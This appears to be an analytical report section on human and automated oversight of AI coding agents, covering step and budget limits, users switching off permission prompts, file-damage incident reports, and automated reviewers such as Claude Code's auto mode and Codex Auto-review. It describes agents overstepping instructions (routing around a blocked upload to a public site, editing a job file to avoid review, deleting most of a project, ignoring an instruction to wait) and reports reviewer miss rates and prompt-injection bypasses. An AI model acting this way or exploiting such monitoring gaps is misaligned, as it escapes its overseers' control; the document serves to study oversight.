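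Friction takes up much less of a user's day at budget checkpoints than at permission prompts. The consequence display took about 17 seconds longer per decision than a short description. That adds 28 minutes to a day with 100 permission prompts and less than a minute to a day with three budget checkpoints, although a checkpoint would have more to show and so could take longer. Users may still resent the friction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite early evidence that people like a system less when it discourages them from relying on it too much. If the question is always the same, users will probably also learn to paste in the same answer.

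**Monitoring for careless approvals** means looking for signs that a reviewer has stopped examining the work. One sign is that review time doesn't grow when the work becomes more complicated. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose two other measures, which they present as new. One is whether the reviewer still asks for more information when the stakes rise. The other is whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as the reviewer tires.

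Measuring review time doesn't interrupt reviewers, but it is a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know about it can leave the window open while they do something else. Attention is harder to fake when it is measured with planted errors, a method Anthropic used once per tester. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also propose that a missed error should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

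Planted errors are a slow way to measure one person's catch rate at budget checkpoints, because each person reviews so few. Someone who reviews three a day, with an error planted in every tenth, would see about six planted errors in a month of 20 working days. If they caught three, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. An employer could fairly judge a whole team this way much sooner than an individual. Each planted error also takes the place of a real review, and someone has to make sure it doesn't end up in the finished work.

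**Rotation** means moving reviewers between tasks, or having them occasionally do the same task without AI to keep their skill. The paper also recommends compulsory breaks and shifts for long-running work. These recommendations are based on research on fatigue and automation, and don't seem to have been tested with people supervising agents.

Rotating reviewers would take a lot of time at a budget checkpoint, because each new reviewer has to understand the task. Ye et al. point out that even a project's own developer struggles to recall its progress after a few days away, and a newcomer starts with no knowledge of it. If a handover raises the fixed time for a review from 5 to 15 minutes, the square-root formula for review intervals makes the best interval 1.7 times as long, so the new reviewers would check the work less often. Breaks demand less of the reviewer, but the agent has to wait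 until the break ends or someone else takes the shift.

Separating the reviewer from whoever benefits removes an obvious motive to approve more budget. Ramp Labs tested this with models. GPT-5.4 extended its own budget 79% of the time under neutral wording, but approved about 59% of runs as a separate controller. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the controller reviewed a different set of runs and earned half a point for refusing. Independence alone didn't make it a good judge, since it decided correctly only 49% of the time.

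If a second person must approve each budget renewal, that person has to learn enough about the task to judge it, and the agent sits idle until they are free. A developer working alone has nobody to ask. A company could instead have a colleague review a sample of past renewals, which wouldn't delay any run. The colleague would find bad approvals only after the agent had spent the money, but the developer would know when approving a renewal that someone might check it later.

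## How users and products removed the pauses

None of these remedies helps if the agent never pauses. Since 2023, companies have raised or removed some of the step limits on their agents, and many users have switched off permission prompts. The evidence on step limits comes from product manuals and complaints on user forums, which show what changed but not how many people wanted the change. For permission prompts, companies have also published usage figures.

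### Early limits in AutoGPT

AutoGPT, an open-source program that became popular in 2023, was the first agent many people tried. It normally waited for the user to authorise its actions, but users could turn on a "continuous mode" that ran without asking. An early version of its manual, *Usage*, advised against this mode and warned that the agent may "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

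A limit on steps prevents an agent from running forever, but it doesn't prevent unauthorised actions. AutoGPT's later manual lists such a limit, which sets the number of times the agent runs in continuous mode. Someone who sets it to 20 approves 20 steps in advance without seeing any of them, and the agent can still do something unauthorised in the first step.

### Cursor's limit on tool calls

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, originally stopped the agent after 10 tool calls. A user copied a message from Cursor into a thread on the company's forum, *Default stop the agent after 10 tool calls*. The message called the agent "an experimental feature" and invited users to write in if they wanted a higher limit. Cursor later raised the limit to 25. At the limit, the agent waited until the user pressed a button or typed "continue", so this was a budget checkpoint measured in tool calls.

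The limit protected users against an agent stuck in a loop, but many reached it on ordinary tasks. In *Get rid of agent limit*, several users asked Cursor to remove it, while others wanted to choose the limit themselves. One user kept telling the agent that the limit no longer applied and that it should never stop. This didn't seem to work, as expected when the counter runs outside the model. Some users also automated the click, as one mentions in *Please remove the 25 agent iterative exectuion limit*.

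Cursor's plans at the time included a limited number of requests, and each continuation counted the same as the original request, according to the thread *How to Continue When 25 Tool Call Limit is Reached*. At 25 calls per request, a task with 100 tool calls took four requests and three clicks. Each click approved more work and used part of the user's allowance. When people in the thread asked for automatic continuation, another user predicted that someone would turn it on and then complain that Cursor "charged and never stopped". Cursor offered a more expensive mode, MAX, in which the agent could make 200 calls before stopping.

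Ordinary subscribers got the higher limit when Cursor changed its pricing in mid-2025. In *Increase the 25 tool calls limit*, a Cursor employee wrote that the new Pro plan allowed 200 calls because, under the new pricing, a run with more calls used up more of the customer's monthly allowance. Team plans and old Pro plans stayed at 25. The agent was no safer on the new plan, yet it could make eight times as many calls between pauses, which suggests that Cursor had chosen the limit largely to control costs. In *Huge thanks to cursor*, one customer described coding for hours without reaching the limit.

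Cursor has since removed it. By April 2026, Cursor's documentation stated that there was no limit on tool calls in a task, and it still did in November. Users can also type `/goal` to give the agent an objective to pursue until it is complete. Cursor's example is fixing all flaky tests, which is where the agent in the overnight example got stuck.

At least one user had expected the pause to work, and in *O3* reported as a bug that the agent had continued past 25 calls. Complaints about stopping continued after Cursor dropped its limit on tool calls. In July 2026, AndrewC, in *Multitask / Agent does not do all*, described an agent that completed a couple of items on a list and then asked whether it could continue. Since the limit was gone, the model had probably stopped on its own. AndrewC wanted the agent to finish everything, but also wanted the screen to show clearly when an agent was waiting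 for an answer. Such a notice would at least keep users from assuming that the work is done.

### Limits that users can set or raise

Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, still has a step limit. Its *AI settings reference* gave the default as 25 model requests in August 2026. A 2025 answer in *How to automatically approve/continue GitHub Copilot terminal commands in VSCode?* gives the same figure, so the default seems not to have changed while Cursor's limit rose and then disappeared. At the limit, the editor prompts the user to decide whether the agent should continue. Under the pricing described in *Tips for Batching Requests in GitHub Copilot's Agent Mode*, pressing "Continue" did not count as another paid request, so the pause took only the user's time.

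A user who asked about the pauses in 2025 was tired of both the permission prompts for commands and the requests to continue. The suggested fix was to turn on auto-approve and raise the request limit to 250. In a run of 250 requests, the default limit pauses the agent nine times before the end, while the higher limit never does. Together, the two changes remove nearly all human review during the run. The user recognised that the dialogs might be there for security, but wanted experienced developers to be able to do without them.

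It isn't clear how long this limit will last. Microsoft is replacing the software that runs agents inside the editor and plans to remove the older version in February 2027. The settings reference describes the limit as the maximum number of requests the agent can make but doesn't specify which version the limit applies to.

Lindy, a service for building AI agents, had a pause limit that users could not change. On the company's forum, a user named Lauren praised the new "pause safeguard" but asked for a way to raise or disable it for one agent, which was copying a large number of files during a change of producer. An employee replied that this wasn't possible and that, as far as they knew, the limit was 75 steps. Lauren gave up on the agent and copied the files by hand, because with all the stopping and starting "it just wasn’t worth it".

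Copying files takes many repetitive steps, usually with little risk in each. A step limit interrupts it as often as it would interrupt dangerous work. If Lindy had let Lauren raise the limit for that one agent, the safeguard could have stayed in place for the others.

Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent from Microsoft's GitHub, has an "autopilot" mode in which it works until it judges the task complete, meets a problem it can't get past, or the user stops it. Users can limit how many times it continues by itself, but there is no limit by default. GitHub describes the limit as a protection against endless loops and considers it especially important when nobody will be there to intervene.

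A user who has switched off every permission prompt can still have a budget. In an example from GitHub, the user gives the agent full permissions but limits it to 10 continuations, so it can take any action without asking until it reaches that limit.

When a user enters autopilot, the program labels full permissions as the recommended choice. If the user declines them, the program automatically refuses every action that would have needed approval, so no autopilot setting lets a person answer permission prompts during a run.

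In July 2026, GitHub added a budget checkpoint based on spending to the same product. GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) describes an optional limit on the credits a session can use. If a user is present, the agent pauses at the limit, the program asks the user to raise it, and the work resumes where it stopped. An unattended run ends at the limit.

### How many people switch off permission prompts

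Claude Code's bypass setting is called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and Anthropic describes it as unsafe in most situations. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, according to mid-2026 usage figures that Anthropic published alongside its experiment with planted commands.

The company also reports that 62% of users have either used bypass or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text commands to the operating system). This figure is harder to interpret because it combines people who switched off every prompt with people who may have exempted one harmless command, and it counts anyone who has done either even once.

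Users can also write allow-rules, which list commands that the agent may run without asking. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one for shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python. Python runs whatever code the agent gives it, including code that deletes files or sends data to a website, so a rule that allows Python is nearly the same as a rule that allows everything. A user who only wanted to stop approving test runs may not have realised this.

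Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all users, about 97% of those who wrote rules had allowed almost any command. If they are shares of only those who wrote rules, about 24% of all users had allowed almost any command.

The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At that rate everyone would have had one within a year, so the growth was bound to slow. The rules have also mattered less since August, because Claude Code ignores the broadest ones when its automated reviewer is on.

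Fewer people seem to switch off the prompts in Amazon's Kiro than in Claude Code. Giri and Raina report that during one week, 13.4% of Kiro's command-line sessions started with `trust-all-tools`, the setting that bypasses the prompts. The difference could come from the users, the kind of work or the number of prompts in each product. The figures for both products leave out sessions in which someone switched the prompts off partway through.

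Giri and Raina explain how a series of reasonable prompts can lead people to turn on the bypass setting. When asked to fix a failing test, Kiro used to request approval before running the tests, before editing the file and before rerunning the tests. These requests added up on longer tasks, and one user complained that needing constant approval "kills momentum". Amazon and Anthropic published their figures while promoting an automated reviewer, so they had a commercial reason to emphasise how many people avoid the prompts. Their counts are still the best available, because only the companies can see which settings people use.

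### Permission levels in Visual Studio Code

Visual Studio Code made auto-approve easier to reach in early 2026. Its February release let users auto-approve everything by typing `/autoApprove` or `/yolo` ("you only live once") in the chat (GitHub, 2026). In March, Microsoft added a menu with three permission levels, which GitHub lists as Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. Microsoft has since renamed and rearranged the levels. The table shows the choices for the current Copilot agent as of November 2026, based on Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*.

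| Setting | When the agent wants to act | When the agent asks a question |
|---|---|---|
| Manual permissions (default) | The user approves anything that the settings don't already allow | It waits for the user |
| Assisted permissions | A second model judges each action, and the user decides on those it doesn't approve | It waits for the user |
| Allow all | The action runs | It waits for the user |
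| Autopilot | The action runs | The software replies automatically |

Even at the manual level, common commands that only read files run automatically, while risky ones such as `rm`, which deletes files, need approval. A user who is tired of a particular prompt can approve that type of command for the session or permanently. Approving `npm run build`, for example, also covers the same command with other options, but not unrelated commands. This gives up much less oversight than switching off all prompts, unless the approved command is one like Python that can do almost anything.

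Microsoft displays a warning the first time a user chooses Allow all or Autopilot. But when an agent works in a worktree, a separate working copy of a project, the session always uses Allow all. The separate copy keeps the agent's edits away from the user's, which may be why Microsoft considers approval prompts unnecessary there. Commands can still affect other files or contact the internet unless the user also turns on a sandbox, which restricts what they can reach.

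Unlike Allow all, Autopilot also removes pauses that the agent itself requests. David Ramel tested an early version in March 2026 for Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot (Preview) for AI Prompts*, using the agent to research and write an article. With default approvals, the agent stopped 9 times in one test and 13 times in another, many of them for routine steps such as counting words.

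Ramel then told the agent to look for the official code repository of a Microsoft product, and to stop and ask if it found more than one. Under Bypass Approvals, the agent asked which one to use and waited. Under Autopilot, it asked the same question, but Ramel was briefly distracted and didn't answer, so the agent chose one itself and continued.

The agent's written reasoning mentioned the conflict between the user's instruction to wait for an answer and the software's automated messages to make a good decision and keep working. In Summer Yue's case, the instruction to wait may have dropped out of the model's context, but here the model still had it. The test was informal and the choice was harmless, but Microsoft's documentation confirms that Autopilot answers such questions by design, so users can't count on an instruction to stop and ask while Autopilot is on.

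Some users regard any remaining pause as a fault. Weekly Project News, a newsletter about software projects, describes a bug report from a Visual Studio Code user whose auto-approve mode still stopped to ask for approval of the agent's plan. Contributors discussed whether the mode should skip that review too. In Claude Code, people reject plans far more often than single actions. If the same is true in Visual Studio Code, skipping the review would remove the pause at which users are most likely to object.

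### Interrupting instead of stopping

People who no longer approve each action may still supervise the agent by watching it and interrupting when something looks wrong. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

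Anthropic's auto-approval data don't prove that the same people changed their habits. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Anthropic suggests that, because manual approval was the default, part of the increase may instead reflect users changing their settings to give the agent more independence as they learned what it could do.

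The 9% interruption rate can also make supervision look closer than it is. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", which is fair in absolute terms, since they let 91 out of 100 turns run without interruption, compared with 95 for new users. Their turns may also last longer. If they lasted twice as long, experienced users would interrupt slightly less often per hour of agent work than new users.

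Still, interrupting has advantages over a scheduled pause. The agent loses no time when nothing is wrong, and the person steps in because of something they saw rather than because the agent reached a preset limit. Interrupting also suits how most people use Claude Code, since the median turn lasts only about 45 seconds and a user at the keyboard soon sees the result.

Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Few people will watch a screen for that long, so most look at it only from time to time.

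Someone who checks an agent every hour, as carefully as in a scheduled review, will find faults just as quickly, but only if they keep checking. If a developer plans to check hourly but leaves at 6 p.m. and returns at 8 a.m., an unpaused agent goes 14 hours without review. With a budget checkpoint, the agent would stop and wait when its budget ran out.

An interruption can also come too late. Avilla's agent reached its cap within seconds, too fast for anyone to read its tool calls. In Cursor, a correction sent to a working agent normally arrives only at the next tool call. This avoids half-finished edits, but a deletion that has already started will finish first. Cursor's command-line version also lets users interrupt the turn itself by pressing Enter again.

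The agent's own questions could fill part of the gap. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, the study found that on more complex tasks, the agent paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These pauses are useful because they come when the model is unsure and don't require the user to be watching. But a confident misunderstanding of the task wouldn't trigger one. And in a mode like Autopilot, the software answers the questions instead of a person.

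Another substitute for pausing is undoing the work afterwards. Cursor saves snapshots of the project's files before the agent makes significant changes, and the user can restore them. Restoring a snapshot can reverse a bad edit to the code, but it can't recall an email or repair a database on another computer, and someone still has to review the work to know that it needs undoing.

Watching the agent can therefore replace a budget checkpoint for short tasks when the user is present and its actions are easy to reverse. It works poorly for overnight runs, which budget checkpoints were meant to protect. A user can also combine the two by switching off permission prompts, watching when possible, and keeping a budget that stops the agent if nobody is there.

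### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* provides the most detailed collection of what goes wrong. It analyzes 290 public reports about agents and users' files, and auto-approval played a part in 80 of them. The evidence concerns permission prompts, and the study has no separate category for budget pauses.

The researchers gathered 290 reports published between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classified 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

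The researchers counted 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of a possible attack and 83 weaknesses that had not been shown to cause harm. The causes overlap. The model's behaviour was a factor in 168 reports, failures in the software around the model in 218 and the user's part in approvals in 105. An auto-approved deletion can belong to all three groups, since the model chose the wrong command, the software failed to block it and the user had switched off the prompt. A prompt would therefore not necessarily have prevented an accident in all 80 cases.

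A Cursor user turned off a protection against deletions so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The protection was still off during a later task, when the agent deleted 90% of the project.

Eighty of the 290 reports, about 28%, mention auto-approve. Whether that is a strong argument against auto-approve depends on how much agent work runs with it on, which nobody has measured for the products and dates in the study. The table shows how the interpretation of the 80 reports changes under three assumptions about that amount. For illustration, it assumes that every report describes one accident and mentions auto-approve whenever it was on.

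| Share of agent work with auto-approve on | Accident rate compared with work where it was off |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 times as high |
| 25% | 1.1 times as high |
| 40% | 0.6 times as high |

The middle row uses 25%, the share of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. If that share held for all the products in the study, auto-approve would make almost no difference to the accident rate. This doesn't show that auto-approve is safe, because the 25% figure dates from mid-2026, after the reports, and covers only one product. Auto-approved sessions may also contain more work than the others, or work on less valuable files.

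The count of 80 could be too low, because people who lose files may not mention which settings were on. The auto-approved share could also be too high if people who personally approved a destructive command are too embarrassed to report it. A fair comparison would need records of ordinary sessions as well as accidents, including the amount of work done under each setting.

The reports are more useful for judging whether a later review would have helped. Where the researchers could tell whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. A budget checkpoint could have helped the last two groups if it showed them what had happened to their files. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably larger, because people seldom report damage they don't know about.

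Where the outcome was known, 40% of reports described damage that the user could not fully repair, such as the loss of personal files without a backup. In another 29%, the damage took substantial work to fix, and in 31% it was easy to reverse. A pause after the damage would have come too late for the first group. Those users would have needed a backup, a sandbox, or a permission prompt that explained the danger.

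## Automated reviewers that answer in the person's place

When a user switches off permission prompts, nobody checks the agent's actions. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft offered an alternative in which a second model reads an action and decides whether it may run. In the experiment where people stopped 13.6% of the planted commands, Anthropic's reviewer stopped 89%. Because these reviewers answer permission prompts, they have been tested on single actions and not on budget pauses.

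### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code first filters out the actions that need no review. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user's rule allowing or forbidding an action usually decides whether it goes ahead. The agent can also read files and edit files in the project folder without review, except for a few protected files such as its own settings. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and the start of a sub-agent. Anthropic exempts project edits because reviewing them would slow ordinary coding, and programmers can inspect them later in the project's version history.

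The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to err toward blocking. If it flags the action, it rereads the same material and reasons in writing before deciding. On 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something. It leaves out the results because a file or web page could contain hidden instructions. But the reviewer may then lack facts it needs. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

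Anthropic instructs the reviewer to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an order. If the user writes "don't push", the reviewer should block every attempt to upload code until the user lifts the ban. But the reviewer rereads the ban from the conversation each time, so compacting the conversation can remove it, as may have happened to Summer Yue's instruction. Anthropic advises users who need a firm limit to write a rule that forbids the action.

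By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as running code straight from the internet, sending sensitive data to outsiders, deploying to production and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. These defaults change over time. In March 2026, Anthropic used pushing directly to a project's main branch as an example of an action to block. By November, according to its documentation, the reviewer allowed this by default for the project the agent is working on. The reviewer is now more permissive on this point even for users who never changed their settings.

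When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the refusal. In one of Anthropic's own cases, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked this, and the software asked the user what to do next.

### A budget of refusals

If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is also a budget, but it counts blocked actions instead of steps or dollars, so it brings in a person when there are signs of trouble, however much work the agent has done.

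The difference matters for the agent that retries a flaky test all night. Its edits stay inside the project, so they skip the reviewer, and rerunning the tests is harmless. The agent could spend hundreds of dollars without a single refusal. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, reports that only about 10% of sessions since mid-May contained a refusal at Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode.

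By Anthropic's figures, the reviewer blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with no dangerous actions would reach the limit of 20 refusals after about 5,000 tool calls, so in a very long session the limit works like an extremely loose step budget. An agent that keeps trying dangerous actions would reach the limit of three refusals much sooner, but the reviewer missed 17% of dangerous actions in one of Anthropic's tests. If the misses are independent, that rate gives a 43% chance that at least one of the first three attempts runs (1 − 0.83³).

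When the limit is reached, the user sees an ordinary permission prompt for the latest action, and approving it turns auto mode back on. The user doesn't have to look at the earlier refusals or the rest of the work, so this review is narrower than the one a budget checkpoint is meant to provide.

In March, Anthropic wrote that an unattended run, with no user interface, would end when it reached the limit. Under the November documentation, the software still refuses blocked actions, but the agent keeps working however many are refused, and the person who started the run is not asked about them.

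Claude Code handles attempts to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, differently. The terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and if nobody answers, Claude Code blocks the deletion and the agent carries on with other work. The user's absence therefore delays the agent by two minutes instead of a night. The same approach wouldn't work for a budget checkpoint, because refusing permission to continue would stop the whole run.

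### From preview to default

Auto mode was optional when Anthropic described it in March 2026. On August 14, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while manual approval remained the default on the Enterprise plan. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the auto mode default to most of its Claude apps. By late November, auto mode was the default on every plan for Claude Code in a terminal or in Visual Studio Code.

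Some sessions still start with manual approval, including sessions for users who had already chosen another default, sessions for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, and unattended runs whose owners haven't set a mode. In an unattended run with manual approval, the software refuses anything that would need a prompt, unless the developer has arranged another way to approve it.

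Anthropic also made it easy to switch to auto mode. When a manual session interrupts the user to ask for approval of a shell command, one of the options is to approve the command and switch. In August, the company stopped charging most subscribers for the reviewer's tokens.

Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic adds that auto mode adopters on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes, though this may be because the most active developers adopted it first.

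### What happens when the reviewer is unsure

The rival products differ most in how they treat doubtful actions.

| Product | The reviewer is unsure | The reviewer judges the action unsafe | Refusals pile up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | It still has to allow or block | It blocks, and the agent looks for another route | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session |
| Codex, Auto-review | It approves or denies | It denies, and the agent finds a safer route or asks the user | The turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
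| Kiro, "Approve for me" | It asks the user | It blocks | Prompts return after 3 blocked steps in a row |
| Visual Studio Code, Assisted permissions | It asks the user | It asks the user | Not applicable, because the user decides |

*Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex stops a turn when too many of the recent reviews in that turn are denials. Mistaken denials scattered across a long session therefore don't add up as they do in Claude Code. After a stop, the user can approve one retry of a denied action.

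In OpenAI's illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the agent would have stopped to ask about all 720. OpenAI estimates that stops fell overall by a factor of roughly 200.

Kiro's reviewer sends actions to the user more often. Giri and Raina report that in one week of internal use at Amazon, permission rules settled about 70% of actions and the reviewer examined the rest. It sent about 2% of those to the user and blocked fewer than 1%, which amounts to about 6 sent and fewer than 3 blocked per 1,000 actions overall. Kiro previously showed 158 permission prompts per 1,000 tool calls, although that figure comes from a different set of sessions. Unlike auto mode, Kiro's reviewer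 is off by default.

In Visual Studio Code, only a person can refuse an action. This keeps the model from blocking useful work, but an agent running overnight has to wait for someone at the first doubtful action. The design also relies on that person to answer well.

Microsoft is also experimenting with letting a model decide whether the agent should keep working. In an optional feature called Advanced Autopilot, a small, fast model checks after each turn whether the original request is complete, and directs the next turn if it isn't. If this model wrongly judges the task unfinished, the agent can keep working and spending, whereas a reviewer that wrongly blocks an action makes the agent retry. Autopilot has already removed the prompts that might have brought the user back.

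### Asking people, or letting them write the rules

In Yan's August 2026 experiment, a simulated assistant took seven actions that users hadn't requested. The experiment shows how much the answer to a doubtful case matters. The table compares its three groups.

| Method | Prompts answered, on average | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
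| Automated reviewer, with prompts for the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

The automated reviewer sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If it had instead blocked every action it flagged as doubtful, none of the seven would have run, but it would also have blocked three actions that the user needed. Asking a person when the reviewer is unsure is therefore not necessarily safer than blocking the action. The script contained only 18 actions, and the model judged each of them once, so catching all seven doesn't show that a reviewer would always catch unrequested actions.

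The rules did worst mainly because people avoided making firm ones. Only 26 of their 140 rules were "allow" or "never", and the rest were "ask". Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Only 10 of 35 people chose a "never" rule for private data, though it would have stopped both attempts to read that data without blocking anything useful. They couldn't have known in advance that it would block nothing useful, and "never" rules elsewhere blocked 11 actions that the user wanted.

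The difference between written rules and approving every action is fairly well supported, but the difference between written rules and the automated reviewer could be due to chance. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, but found similar results after excluding them. Developers might write stricter rules than these participants, who had nothing real at stake. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid recursive deletes outright.

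### How much the reviewers miss

Before releasing auto mode, Anthropic tested its reviewer on two sets of dangerous actions. The reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 actions in which a real agent had gone beyond its instructions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for actions like these could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 were also all actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterward, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed.

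In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness with 128 vague or broad requests, such as cancelling "my stale job" when several similar jobs existed. The agent took 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode let 115 (81%) through. It also blocked about 20% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues point out that their result isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because their tests put permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

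Of the 115 misses, 51 were file edits that never reached the reviewer. When the usual command for cancelling a job wasn't available, the agent sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs. This achieved the same result through a tool that Anthropic had exempted from review, though the agent wasn't trying to evade review. The reviewer also missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions that did reach it. These tests date from April. Anthropic's current block list covers some of the same cases, such as commands that affect other people's jobs on a shared cluster, but ordinary project edits still skip review.

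Another limitation is that a command's text doesn't always show what the command will do. Wu and colleagues, who built the Caper system, give the example of a command that clears old build files and rebuilds the program. Projects define "clean" differently, so the same command deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another. In their test of 682 tasks, Anthropic's auto mode reduced the share that ended in harm from 19.7% without any approval to 14.8%, but it also reduced the share completed safely from 57.4% to 44.0%. They ran auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and reviewer, so Anthropic's own product may do better.

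Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about the project it was protecting. On further attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the updated reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate over both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%. If the reviewer had originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, its miss rate on them would have fallen to about 8%, so the improvement doesn't seem to come only from attacks that Anthropic had studied.

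Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The attacks succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

The zero success rate is weak evidence about the reviewer, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With permission checks bypassed, an average of 0.09% succeeded. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. The Codex result is more informative because the success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review. The Codex model and its reviewer are no longer OpenAI's latest.

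The attackers had also tuned their methods on an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to the models tested. Later in August, the security researcher Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode in three or four of every five runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. The samples were tiny, but they show that the true success rate isn't zero for every attack.

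### Limiting what the agent can reach

Sandboxing reduces approval prompts without using a model to judge actions. The operating system restricts which files and internet addresses a command can reach, so the agent can run commands inside those limits without approval. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. In OpenAI's breakdown, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, so the sandbox prevented far more reviews than the automated reviewer handled.

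A sandbox is most useful against harmful actions that the reviewer is likely to miss. For example, the reviewer may see only the name of a harmless-looking script that sends passwords to an outsider, but a sandbox without internet access still blocks the transfer. Willison, responding to Anthropic's results, wanted more independent confirmation and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

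However, the limits must still let the agent do its work. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because users must configure each new capability and many tasks need the internet. It also warns that a sandboxed command can still delete the folder the agent is working in. In Visual Studio Code, the sandbox covers terminal commands but not all other tools.

Sandboxing and automated review can work together. In Claude Code, the agent can list the internet addresses that a sandboxed command needs, and the reviewer can allow access to them for that command alone. A mistaken approval then exposes less than it would if the agent had unrestricted access.

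### Objections and replies

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that guarding one model with another is circular, because text that misleads the agent may also mislead the reviewer. The agent and reviewer are often closely related models. Claude Code's default reviewer is Claude Sonnet 5, and if that model is unavailable, the reviewer can be the same model as the agent. OpenAI's reviewer is "itself a Codex agent with a narrower job", according to a reply in the forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*.

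Shared blind spots would be a serious problem because the reviewer sees only actions that the agent has already chosen. If both models make the same mistakes, the reviewer will miss a larger share of the agent's own errors than of commands from elsewhere. Anthropic's figures fit this pattern, with miss rates of 17% for real agents' actions, 11% for the planted commands and 5.7% for the artificial data leaks. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and the 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the difference may have other causes.

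Even identical models can reach different decisions when given different material. Claude Code's reviewer doesn't see a web page that misled the agent or the agent's reasons for acting on it. Anthropic found that the reviewer did worse when it could see the agent's messages and tool results. Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that using unrelated models isn't enough. Their agent and reviewer came from different companies, but the reviewer still couldn't see what a script would do. Showing the reviewer the script's effects helped much more.

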